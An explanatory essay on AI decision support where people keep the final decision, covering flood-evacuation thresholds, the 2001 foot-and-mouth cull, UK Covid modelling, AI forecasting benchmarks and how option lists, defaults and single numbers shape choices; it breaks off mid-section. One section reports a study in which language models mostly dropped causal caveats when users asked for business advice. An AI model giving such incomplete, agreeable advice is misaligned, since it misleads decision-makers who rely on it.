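# AI decision support when people keep the final decision: when the arrangement works and when it fails

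## What does it mean for a system to model consequences while a person decides?

A decision support system is software that informs a decision a person formally makes. Governments use such systems to prepare for disasters, courts to decide on bail, and companies to set prices and order stock. AI has widened the range of outputs, which now runs from forecasts to simulations of how a crowd might react to an announcement. An identifiable person keeps the right to approve, reject or choose something else. How much of the decision that person still makes depends a good deal on what the software delivers.

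When a storm surge approaches a low-lying district behind a dike, a flood model estimates how many people will die if the district evacuates tonight, evacuates tomorrow, or stays. An official has to choose among these options, and any of them can turn out badly. If people stay and the dike breaks, many of them will drown. If they leave and the dike holds, the official has emptied the district unnecessarily, and residents may ignore the next warning, as CNN (2018) pointed out in a report on evacuation timing.

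Dutch authorities rehearsed a choice much like this one in Waterproef, the largest evacuation exercise ever held in the Netherlands. Kolen and van Gelder (2018) went back over it in *Risk-Based Decision-Making for Evacuation in Case of Imminent Threat of Flooding*. The water authorities put the chance of flooding at 40–45%. A national team estimated that a flood would kill 10,000 people if nobody ordered an evacuation, 4,000 after a partial evacuation and 2,000 after a full one. The decision-makers put off the call for a full evacuation until the next day and watched how the threat developed. (The water authorities and the national team supplied these numbers, but a flood model could produce every one of them, and the choice would be no easier.)

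### Four kinds of output

A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen. The 40–45% is a forecast, and so are the alerts that a system planned for Dublin will give up to 21 hours before severe weather, according to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026). Even a very good forecast can leave open what to do. A training question in *Forecasting*, from the US university consortium for atmospheric research UCAR, gives the trainee a 14% chance that a cyclone will strike, landfall in 72 hours, and a community that needs 30 hours to evacuate. The trainee can do nothing, since the storm will probably miss; schedule an evacuation to begin in 42 hours; or start phoning agency heads and elected officials now to get them thinking about it. The 14% is consistent with all three options, so the trainee has to know other things to choose among them, such as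 how long it takes to get those officials to agree.

A scenario model is software that produces conditional scenarios, such as "if you order a full evacuation and the dike fails, about 2,000 people will die." It must assume how people will respond to the order, which a plain flood forecast doesn't need to do. Georgakakos's *Incorporating Forecast and Public Response Uncertainty in Agency Timing Decisions* treats that response as a source of uncertainty separate from the uncertainty in the forecast.

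Some newer tools try to simulate people's response to a decision directly. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates an outdoor graduation ceremony with 12,278 attendees. A language model chooses a destination for each attendee and gives a reason, and a conventional physics engine moves them there. A planner can close an exit, add police or reword the announcement, watch what happens, then rewind and try something else. Li and colleagues do not present the results as calibrated forecasts or final recommendations.

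A set of options lists what the official might do. In Waterproef, the options were full evacuation, partial evacuation and no evacuation. The decision-makers instead waited a day, a choice that had no death estimate. A list can also divide a choice more finely. The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* recounts that before Hurricane Florence in 2018, South Carolina ordered 1 million people to leave, then reduced the number to 870,000 when updated forecasts no longer covered three southern counties. That reduction would not have been possible if the only options were to evacuate the whole coast or no one.

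A ranked recommendation puts the options in order, or simply names one: evacuate tonight. To get there from the scenarios somebody has to supply a rule for weighing deaths, money and probability against each other. Kolen and van Gelder write theirs out. Evacuation is worth ordering when the expected losses that it prevents exceed what it costs, which gives a minimum probability of flooding:

$$P > \frac{s_2 V + C_2}{(s_0 - s_1)V + C_1}$$

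Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the deaths in a flood without and with evacuation, and $s_2$ is the number of people whom the evacuation itself kills, in traffic accidents or while staff move hospital patients. $C_1$ is the value of the goods that people carry to safety, $C_2$ is the economic cost of evacuating, and $V$ is the money value of one life. For a coastal flood in the western Netherlands they set $V$ at €6.7 million, $s_2$ at 25 and $C_2$ at €6 billion, and let $C_1$ range from €12 million to €12 billion because nobody knows it well. The rule then favours evacuation above these probabilities of flooding:

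| Lives that evacuation would save | Counting deaths only | Counting money too, €12 billion of goods saved | Counting money too, €12 million of goods saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25% | 49% | never |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 33% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 24% | 46% |
| 6,000 | 0.4% | 12% | 15% |

With 1,000 lives at stake, an official who counts only deaths should order an evacuation once the chance of flooding reaches 2.5%. One who also counts money, and expects to save few goods, should wait until it reaches 92%, even if both officials have the same forecast and scenarios.

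In Waterproef, where evacuation could save 8,000 lives, the threshold is 9–12%, far below the forecast 40–45%, and Kolen and van Gelder conclude that the evacuation order should already have been given. Waiting raises the threshold, because fewer people can still get away. If a day's delay cut the number of lives that evacuation could save to 2,000, the upper estimate would rise from 12% to 46%. If the forecast stayed the same, the delay alone would change the formula's result from evacuating to staying, without anyone having decided to stay.

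Kolen and van Gelder turn the formula into a diagram with a red zone, where the economic calculation favors evacuation, and a green zone, where it doesn't. They say that their method "does not prescribe the decision", which is true in the sense that an official may ignore it. But output of this sort is still a recommendation because it specifies an action.

People outside the control room can lose track of these differences too. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *When the waters rise, can AI deliver reliable flood warnings?* (2026) describes an exploratory test of 36 AI answers to urgent flood questions from families in six African countries. Most of the first-response advice was useful, but the answers sometimes presented seasonal forecasts and old alerts in a way that a reader could mistake for a current local warning. Because the test was small and its author reported it in a newspaper,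 it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The confusion matters because a seasonal outlook only describes what may happen in the coming weeks, whereas an evacuation instruction means that an official has already made a decision.

### Where the automation stops

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a way to describe how much of a decision the software handles. It divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can make each function anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system.

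In the flood case, gauges and satellites measure the water levels, and the model analyses them to estimate the probability of flooding and the number of deaths. Then somebody selects an option, and a person or program carries it out by sending phone alerts and dispatching buses. When a person keeps the decision, automation stops before selection starts or partway through it. Forecasts and conditional scenarios are part of analysis. Software that lists options has already done a little of the selection, because the official probably won't consider a plan missing from the list, and software that ranks them has done most of it. If the city set the model to send alerts automatically whenever the probability of flooding passed 12%, the official's only part in the decision would be having agreed to that threshold.

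Products can be hard to classify in practice. Hantz Févry's company, Geolava, sells cities a tool that predicts which roads and drains will fail. In Tom's Guide's *Will your neighborhood flood during a hurricane?*, he calls it "decision support, not a decision-maker" and says that engineers and city staff make the decisions. He also says that no city has the staff to inspect everything every month, so the tool gives planners a prioritised picture of where to look first. This is a ranked recommendation about inspections, and if a crew only ever reaches the top of the list, the ranking determines which culverts go uninspected.

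Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An official who used to phone the dike wardens and now reads a dashboard formally makes the same decision, but with different information.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to take a decision, and real authority is actual control over which option is chosen. Usually the same person has both, but economists have a formal model of how different people can hold them. In Rhode Island, formal authority over evacuations lies with local officials, who normally confer by telephone with the state and the National Weather Service. The State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* mentions computer models as helpful in deciding "if or when to evacuate". If an official gets a ranked list at two in the morning, has ten minutes to decide, and simply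 approves the top option, she still has all the formal authority, but most of the real authority lies with the people who chose the value of $V$ and wrote the list.

Frequent agreement with the software doesn't show whether the person is still making the decision. An official who has followed the model's recommendation ten times out of ten may have checked it each time and found it right. It matters more whether she would have noticed a bad recommendation and could have refused it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about human oversight, in which a person reviews a system's output and can change, reject or stop it. They argue that the overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it.

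By that standard the Waterproef decision-makers had plenty of real authority, since they waited even though the death estimates pointed strongly towards leaving. But they may not have used it well. Kolen and van Gelder calculate that the delay made sense only if a life was worth between €0.4 million and €1.9 million, and their own calculation used €6.7 million. The choice doesn't seem to show how the decision-makers valued a life, since nobody had told them what an evacuation would cost. Kolen and van Gelder themselves suggest that the missing figures may explain the wait. Either way, people can be fully in charge of a decision and still choose worse than a simple formula would have.

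### Why leave the decision to a person?

One reason to leave the final decision to a person is accountability. *The Future is Coded* (Esposito and De Cremer, 2025) describes decision theatres, rooms with large screens and simulation software where officials can ask "what if?" and see a new projection within seconds. It argues that human officials must answer for choices made with AI input, because AI has no sense of public duty. Voters can remove a mayor who ordered a disastrous evacuation, but they can't hold a flood model to account. This is a good argument for having somebody answerable, but it doesn't show that the person's judgement improves the decision. If the person had no realistic chance of deciding otherwise, the public has someone to blame but no extra protection.

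The table above also shows the need for value judgements. No amount of flood data can determine $V$, or whether a death on a motorway jammed by the evacuation order counts the same as a drowning the order would have prevented. Houston's mayor faced roughly that question before Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The evacuation ahead of Hurricane Rita in 2005 had led to about 100 deaths, and he told residents to prepare at home. One estimate puts Harvey's deaths in the city at 78.

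A society can settle such weights beforehand. The Dutch parliament has accepted an economic value for loss of life in setting flood defences, and Kolen and van Gelder suggest that planners could also fix a factor for risk aversion in advance. Doubling the weight on the losses that evacuation prevents halves the threshold for evacuating. Settling the weights in advance may well be better than leaving them to whichever official is on duty, but people still make the value judgement.

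The remaining reason is that people have knowledge the model lacks. When five emergency planners from one university tried the WhatIf simulator, one of them noticed that the simulated crowd gathered in orderly groups while a gunman was attacking. She questioned the simulated attendees and found that they were seeking agreement within their groups before moving, which real people in that much danger would be unlikely to do. Anyone who relied on the simulated casualty count would have been planning for unrealistic crowd behavior. The planners also learned from the simulation that people with accessibility needs might have to cross the whole stadium to reach the only exit with a ramp, a problem that had never come up in their earlier tabletop exercises. Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the tool led to better plans than those exercises would have.

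Local knowledge can also help with timing. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026) reports that the charity GiveDirectly sent cash to 3,250 people in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024 before the water peaked. To do this, the charity combined flood forecasts, some from Google's AI system, with residents' knowledge of flood patterns and water levels. The account relies on the charity's own report and doesn't separate the residents' contribution from that of the forecasts.

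Each of these reasons assumes that the person actually uses the authority, and there are grounds to doubt that. In many places an official makes an evacuation call once in a career or less, so they have little experience for judging the system's output, and little time to do it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. Someone could hold the right to decide for years and hardly ever exercise it, even if the records showed a human decision every time. Detecting this requires looking at what people do when the output is wrong, and at whether results get better or worse when they depart from it.

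## How reliable are scenario models, and how have governments used them?

In Waterproef, the Dutch evacuation exercise, the water authorities put the chance of flooding at 40–45%. Anyone can score a number like that once the storm has passed. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave and the outcome $o$, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

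$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A 40% forecast of a flood scores 0.36 if the flood happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. One flood is too little evidence to judge a forecaster, but the average score over a few hundred events separates good forecasters from bad ones.

The death estimates in the same exercise are much harder to check. The national team gave one for each of the three evacuation options. In a real flood, the officials would have picked one option and learned only its death toll, so they could not have checked the other two estimates. If the dike had held, they could not have checked any of the three.

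This also means that officials who follow a scenario model will mostly discover the errors that made an option look too good. They choose the option, it goes badly, and somebody fixes the model. If the model makes an option look much worse than it is, officials reject it, and the error remains because neither they nor the model's builders learn much about how the option would have turned out.

When modellers can't observe a scenario's outcome, they have other ways to check the model. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) draws on policy documents and 24 interviews with scientists, advisers and policy-makers, and describes three kinds of check: comparing the model's output with independent data, confirming that it reproduces the data that went into it, and comparing it with other models. In an epidemic, the independent data usually don't exist because no comparable epidemic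 has happened. The other two checks are worth doing, but several models can pass both while sharing a wrong assumption about a policy that nobody has tried.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Vets traditionally control foot-and-mouth, a viral disease of livestock, by slaughtering infected animals and any that may have been in contact with them. When the disease broke out in the UK in 2001, the agriculture ministry was unprepared for its severity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Modeling disease spread* (2009) recounts how an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers stepped in to help develop a containment policy.

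The modellers simulated the spread of infection between farms. In one of the models that Christley and colleagues examine, each farm is a single unit that is susceptible, incubating, infectious or slaughtered. The chance that one farm infects another falls with distance and depends on the number of animals of each species on both farms. The modellers estimated the transmission rates by fitting the model to the epidemic so far, then ran it forward under different control policies. The results favoured the "contiguous cull", which meant slaughtering the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on all neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

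*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that national culling policies began on 27 March. By the end of the epidemic, 2,026 farms had been infected, and the authorities had pre-emptively culled the animals on another 8,570. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that nearly six million animals died. About two million of those died because movement restrictions kept them from pasture or because farmers could no longer sell them.

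David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, defended the models before a parliamentary inquiry with a graph. The modelling team at Imperial College had used data up to 29 March to draw curves for different policies, and later cases closely followed the curve for the policy the government adopted. King told the inquiry that "the prediction was not too bad". The forecast was impressive, but the dispute is about whether the cull was necessary, which depends on the curves for the policies the government didn't adopt.

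Critics think the epidemic was already on its way down. A review that Christley and colleagues quote puts the peak in new infections at 19–21 March and the peak in reported cases at 26 March, before the new measures took effect. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, similarly conclude that the spread was under control seven days before the contiguous cull started. If these dates are right, the Imperial curves began three days after reported cases had peaked. (Three days of falling counts would have been hard to recognise as a peak at the time, so this isn't a charge of bad faith.)

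In the cull's favour, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, simulated the epidemic again and found that fewer farms lose livestock under a national contiguous cull. Modellers at the University of Warwick also predict that the outbreak would have been much larger and longer if only infected farms had lost their animals. These results are hard to weigh because they come from the same kind of model that the critics distrust. Matt Keeling, one of Tildesley's co-authors, helped build one of the 2001 models. If such models overstate how easily the virus passes between neighbouring farms, they will overestimate the cull's benefit now for the same reason they did in 2001.

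There were reasons to distrust the models' details. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that Keeling's model captured the regional pattern of spread well, but that simulations identified only about 12% of the farms that reported cases. One modeller told Christley and colleagues that the farm database could place a farm in the middle of the North Sea. A lecture abstract from Hokkaido University says the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and on improbable biological assumptions.

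The dates are fairly strong evidence that the contiguous cull did not start the epidemic's decline, but much weaker evidence on whether it shortened the long tail of cases that followed. The review that gives the March dates also acknowledges that the models showed, quite early, that the traditional policy as previously carried out would not prevent a very large epidemic. The cull may still have saved more farms than it emptied of livestock, and no data from 2001 will settle whether it did.

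Ministers had formal authority, but King and the modellers seem to have held much of the real authority. King told the inquiry that their advice had been "This is how you will bring it under control", which is a recommendation. The government wanted a way to contain the disease, and it apparently did not ask for an independent test of the models first, since *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) describes a culling policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models".

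"Driven" may be too strong a word, though. The review that Christley and colleagues quote argues that the cull appealed mainly because it was simple, and that a clear rule has logistical and political value during chaos. Ministers could have wanted such a rule anyway and used the models to justify it. Christley and colleagues argue more generally that a model's authority may sometimes come more from its political function than from anyone's belief in its quality.

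### Covid-19: what ministers asked for

The evidence on Covid-19 is much fuller, because the official UK inquiry took testimony from many of the people involved. The chair's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), describes how a modelling group called SPI-M-O gave its results to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. The modellers estimated how fast the virus was spreading, how many people it would put in hospital or kill, and what difference measures such as school closures would make.

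The government asked the modellers many detailed questions but didn't clearly tell them what it was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said that the questions were often "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to model very specific policy options overwhelmed the group. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, testified that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he couldn't tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The group did not model the implications of lockdowns until mid-March 2020, according to a passage of the inquiry's findings reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

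The scientists were guessing what politicians would tolerate, and the politicians had no detailed analysis that might have led them to consider a lockdown. According to the inquiry's press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a mandatory lockdown had become unavoidable by the time anyone considered one. Ministers formally made the decision on 23 March, after clear advice to lock down, but by then they had few alternatives.

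For the rest of 2020, ministers plainly had real authority as well, and used it against the advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* records that England eased most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk, and that the government imposed only weak restrictions in the autumn despite warnings. ("Ministers" here means rather few people, since the inquiry found that much of the decision-making bypassed the Cabinet.)

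In the autumn, the government had to decide whether to impose a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring cases down. In September, a briefing paper for the Chancellor described its economic effects as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". Hallett points out that the paper did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, so it gave the Chancellor nothing to compare those effects with. In late October, Boris Johnson was still writing "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis" on a strategy paper. England went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thinks that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened or possibly prevented it.

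Part of the problem was that no model covered both the epidemic and the economy. The Treasury's chief economic adviser considered a combined model unworkable, other witnesses thought it possible, and Hallett wants the government to try to develop one. Robert Harrison, who came to the Covid response from national security, told a UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing on 27 November 2025 that he was struck to find no domestic equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee. That committee gives decision-makers a single version of the evidence on foreign policy and security.

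### Covid-19: what ministers made of the answers

The inquiry found that ministers also failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, said that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions" but that people often took them that way. This confusion can damage a good model's reputation. If a scenario shows hospitals overflowing unless the government acts, and the government acts and prevents it, anyone who took the scenario for a forecast will conclude that the modellers were wrong.

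Vallance also wrote in his private notes in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". If cases double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them about fivefold, so a minister who can't follow this has little chance of judging the effect of a delay. The modellers wrote explainer documents, briefed journalists and eventually seconded two of their members to the government's Covid taskforce, but the inquiry found that the misunderstandings persisted.

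Simplifying the model could also backfire. In January 2021 government departments received a "toy model" of the epidemic, meant for teaching. The Treasury modified it, and Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, objected that she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to do so. She had already found substantial flaws in another Treasury model.

Members of the advisory groups rarely learned what happened to their advice, and one chair said that it "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". So the modellers often couldn't tell which of their scenarios ministers had used. They also couldn't see the outcomes of the options that ministers rejected.

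SAGE's minutes also gave one consensus view, which made them easy to use but left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, warned that a single view gives policy-makers "an overly limited set of options". Hallett judges that the consensus approach worked on balance. She quotes a deputy chief medical officer who thought a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which one to listen to. She would add confidence levels to the minutes, and a menu of possible measures.

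Things went better in 2021. *Chapter 5*, the UK government's official account of the modelling, says the models influenced the roadmap out of lockdown that spring. The inquiry found that when the Delta variant arrived, all four UK governments delayed their planned relaxations and weighed the level of infection against the protection from vaccines. By then officials had a process for sorting requests for scientific advice, and the head of the Covid taskforce was attending the modellers' meetings. Ministers also had a year's experience and a vaccine, so it's hard to say how much the better working relationship contributed.

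The inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. This estimate has the same weakness as the scenarios the inquiry examined, because it comes from a model of something that didn't happen. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's complaint that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

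Both sides had been involved in the policy debate. The figure comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College, whose modelling had contributed to the government's advice, and Heneghan had taken part in a meeting of dissenting scientists with Johnson in September 2020. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, given how fast infections were rising, but its size is much less certain because epidemic models typically treat people's behaviour as fixed unless the government intervenes. Ferguson told the inquiry that very few models try to predict how behaviour will change. If a model leaves out voluntary changes, its estimate of the lockdown's effect can include the effect of those changes.

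### How well do AI systems forecast?

AI forecasters are at least easy to score. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% to every question. Researchers later combined the forecasts of twelve language models and couldn't distinguish the combined forecast's accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people.

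*Foresight Arena* reports early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark that compares language models with the general public and with superforecasters, who are exceptionally good at prediction. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the public scored 0.121. The best language models did about as well as the public, at 0.122, when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets, and scored 0.136 when they couldn't.

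By November 2025 the developers of one system claimed to have closed the gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On three sets of ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters scored 0.074, 0.111 and 0.115, and the best language model on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 0.107, 0.133 and 0.145. The developers were testing their own product, and they acknowledge that ForecastBench is relatively easy. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and a small test can miss one.

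Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a different contest that sets an ensemble of top AI systems from earlier rounds against about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions (*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, 2025). Metaculus titled its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", according to the reference list of *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026).

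The two results may differ because the Metaculus questions were harder, the systems were different, or the technology improved during the year. Both results are now old for this field. Accuracy has risen with larger models and better search, so human experts may no longer have a comfortable lead. It's quite plausible that an official in late 2026 could get a forecast from software as good as one from a panel of specialists.

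That would help with the 40–45% in Waterproef. It wouldn't do much for the death estimates, because a model can be excellent at forecasting and still be wrong about the effect of an action. Suppose a system learns that a government has just locked down, and has to estimate next month's deaths. It should probably raise its estimate, because governments lock down when hospitals are filling up. This will earn it a good Brier score. But a minister who reads the higher number as the effect of the lockdown will have it backwards. Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

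$$P(\text{deaths} \mid \text{lockdown}) \neq P(\text{deaths} \mid do(\text{lockdown}))$$

The left side is the probability of a given number of deaths in places where a lockdown happens to be in force. The right side is the probability of that number if someone imposes a lockdown, whatever the circumstances. A minister deciding whether to impose a lockdown needs the second probability, but tournaments of ordinary forecasting questions reward accurate estimates of the first.

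### What happens when someone asks a language model for a plan?

Language models can explain this distinction, but they often leave it out when asked for advice. Okumura (2026) wrote six short business cases for *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, each with a correlation that didn't justify a causal conclusion. In one, companies that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings. The agents may have made meetings unnecessary, or companies that already wanted fewer meetings may have bought the agents.

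He gave four models two versions of each case. In one, he asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other, he asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as reverse causation, or mentioned the need for something like a control group. Vague advice such as "please consider carefully" didn't count.

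| Model | Cautious answers, academic request | Cautious answers, request for advice | After a request to reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second experiment. After each piece of advice, Okumura asked the model in one sentence to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships. Most of the missing caveats then appeared, so the models could evidently produce them.

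Nearly all the answers that were still cautious when users asked for advice came from one of the six cases, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user already had a direction in mind and wanted help proposing or explaining it, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, and since it depends on a single case, something else about that case could explain it.

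The comparison also has limits. The academic prompt included an explicit request for causal scrutiny, so a high score there mainly shows that the models do what the user asks. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own, although Okumura graded 50 of them without seeing its marks and agreed with it on 90%. The cases were about companies adopting AI, so the results may not apply to public policy. Even so, a manager who asked for a plan usually got one with no specific warning that the evidence didn't support it. The Chancellor's circuit-breaker briefing, which was written by people, had a similar gap.

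### Simulated people and faster scenarios

Simulated populations like the graduation crowd in WhatIf might eventually fill the gap that Ferguson described. But in an informal check, the planner who questioned WhatIf's simulated guests found that they behaved in ways real people under attack probably wouldn't.

To validate a simulator properly, researchers would take an order that a government gave, simulate the public's response, and compare the result with the record. The model's training data may describe the event, so the test would need events too recent or obscure to be included. One success wouldn't show how people would respond to an order that nobody has given, which is what planners want to know. A simulator that correctly predicted responses to many different orders would deserve some trust, and more than the foot-and-mouth models did in March 2001.

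The UK government has experimented with simulation on a small scale. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, head of foresight at a Cabinet Office data centre, describes exploring "digital twins", virtual replicas of real systems that officials can use to test a change before making it. He has also used AI to build policy games and tools for exploring tax and spending, often in less than a day and without writing code. He doesn't report whether any of this improved a decision, and he admits he doesn't always fully understand the underlying code.

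In one of Ancell's scenarios for the next five years, ministers query analytical systems directly, without an analyst. The toy model is a reason to worry about that. When Treasury officials modified it in 2021, McLean was there to object, but ministers working without an analyst might have nobody to do that.

In a pilot, an Australian state government used language models to work through thousands of pages of policy documents and draft scenarios of possible futures. The researchers' promotional page, QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*, reports 60–70% fewer staff hours, about 60% lower costs, and eight scenarios instead of the usual four. It gives no measure of whether the scenarios were better or helped anyone make a better decision. In the abstract of their paper, *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, Picavet, Maroni and colleagues conclude that the project showed AI's potential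 to support human decisions, but that experts still have to validate the output.

The government could have measured quality, though it would have taken longer. It could have given the AI-assisted scenarios to one planning team and conventional ones to another, then had outsiders judge the two plans without knowing which was which. This would have shown whether eight scenarios led anyone to notice something that four had missed, but not which plan would work.

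Practitioners cite saved time more often than better quality as a benefit of AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written jointly with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight specialists in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users used it to develop scenarios. Saving time was named as a benefit by 39%, and better quality or scope by 7%. One comment in the report puts the gain in speed at only 10–15%, far below the Australian figure. All of this is self-reported. Of the people who used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't used it. Experience may have improved users' opinion of AI, or enthusiasts may have been the first to try it.

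## How can a system shape a decision that it does not make?

An official who receives eight scenarios instead of four still makes the decision. But the software and the people who built it have already determined which options she sees, which consequences appear beside each one, how the uncertainty is expressed, and the order and wording of it all. Any of these can change what a careful person decides, even if every statement on the screen is true.

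### Options and outcomes

An official with an hour to decide probably won't think of a plan missing from the software's list, such as moving people to the upper floors of tall buildings. The omission is hard to notice because nothing on the list is wrong.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems exercise authority largely by forming the set of options before anyone chooses. A person can then follow a ranked path while appearing in every way to have chosen it. Ji's argument is philosophical and mostly concerns choices such as a career, where people are still working out what they want. A flood official has clearer aims but depends just as much on the list of options.

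Ji also points out that a system has to translate what matters into something it can measure, so that need, for example, becomes a predicted cost. In the flood case, harm becomes deaths and euros. Kolen and van Gelder's evacuation rule has no term for residents who ignore the next warning because this one was a false alarm. Suppose a planner prices that loss of trust at $T$ = €2 billion (an invented figure), which the city pays only if it evacuates and the dike holds. With 1,000 lives and €12 billion of goods at stake, the minimum probability for evacuating becomes

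$$\frac{s_2V + C_2 + T}{(s_0 - s_1)V + C_1 + T} = \frac{0.17 + 6 + 2}{6.7 + 12 + 2} \approx 39\%$$

Without the extra term, the threshold for recommending evacuation was 33%. If the forecast is 36%, the version without the term recommends evacuating and the version with it recommends staying. An official who sees only the recommendation can't tell which version she is using.

### A single number for an uncertain river

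For weeks before the Red River flood of 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The river crested at 54.35 feet, according to the service's *Forecasting Methodology*. MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007) reports that the flood forced 50,000 people in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, across the river, to leave their homes.

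The National Weather Service later interviewed people who had used its predictions, and its *Service Delivery* reports that many of them took the outlook's two predicted river peaks for a minimum and a maximum. The lower peak assumed no further rain or snow, and the higher one assumed a normal amount. The river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in 6 of the 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997, so that figure was roughly a median.

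Repetition made this worse. The agency gave the same figure in February and March, and kept citing it after a blizzard in early April while its forecasters worked out the effect of the new snow. Users "locked in" on 49 feet. That was also only 0.2 feet above the record flood of 1979, which the city had survived, so the figure reassured people who might have worried about a vaguer warning.

From 14 April the Weather Service raised its flood forecast from 50 feet to 54 in steps of a foot or less. Crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to redirect their efforts to critical facilities or higher neighbourhoods. The Weather Service hadn't told the city to raise the levees, but a forecast of another foot of water makes adding a foot to the levees seem like the obvious response.

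A range might have helped. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which people who saw uncertainty estimates correctly took precautions, and correctly held off, more often than people who saw a single value. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, adds that such benefits don't depend on higher education. But the Red River users disagreed about what they wanted. Some asked for a single best estimate, others for a range, and some said they would use only the top of the range. The display's designer has to choose what to show, and that choice will change how high some of these people build.

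### Order, defaults and wording

Ranking the options is the most obvious way for a system to influence a choice. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors who approve results after a system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set a default. He notes that questioning the ranking takes extra work and that the deadline is usually close. His article is a commentary without measurements, but his description also fits an official working from a ranked list at two in the morning.

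A default is what happens if the official does nothing. Two systems with identical forecasts can have different defaults. One sends the evacuation order at ten o'clock unless she cancels it, and the other sends nothing until she signs. If a call with the hospital keeps her busy until eleven, the district evacuates under the first system but not the second. Defaults can also affect people who have time to decide. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines status quo bias as a preference for the current state of affairs, with inaction as the default, even when a change has positive expected value.

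Anchoring is the pull that an initial number exerts on later estimates. For *Bias by Necessity* (2026), researchers had people make eight numerical estimates and showed them a number either before or after the background information. They measured the pull with

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{|\text{estimate} - \text{anchor}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{anchor}|}$$

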